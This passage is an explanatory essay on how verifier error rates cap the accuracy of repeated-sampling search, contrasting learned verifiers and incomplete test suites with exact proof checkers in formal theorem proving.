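A verifier can make two kinds of mistake, and they have very different effects on a long search. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses a program that writes many independent solutions and returns one that the verifier accepts. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, α the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong one, and β the chance that it rejects a correct one. With enough attempts, the program's accuracy approaches

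$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}$$

Suppose 10% of solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones. The program's accuracy cannot rise above 64%, however many solutions it writes. On harder problems, where only 1% of solutions are correct, the limit falls to 14%. A shift towards harder problems can therefore make the answers much less reliable even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

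An exact checker removes this limit. In formal theorem proving, a program writes a proof in a precise language, and a proof checker checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Assuming the checker works correctly, α is zero, so every accepted proof is valid. If 1% of attempts are correct, the chance of finding a proof is 63% after 100 independent attempts and 99% after 500.

A theorem prover may still use a value network to decide which partial proofs to extend, and that network can fail on unfamiliar problems just as KataGo's does. A wrong estimate may waste most of the search or cause it to miss the only route to a proof, but it cannot make the proof checker accept a false proof. This holds under any distribution shift because the checker does not use the network's estimates, but it does not show how many more theorems a prover would miss on unfamiliar problems. The prover can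 also report that it found no proof, whereas a Go program has to choose a move even when its search has not settled the position.

Yu and colleagues mention code generation alongside theorem proving as a task where a program can reliably select correct solutions. For code generation, this is true only if the tests are complete. The game programs that omitted a rule still passed every test, so an ordinary test suite is closer to a learned verifier than to a proof checker. But a proof checker checks only the formal statement, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone has translated the original question incorrectly.
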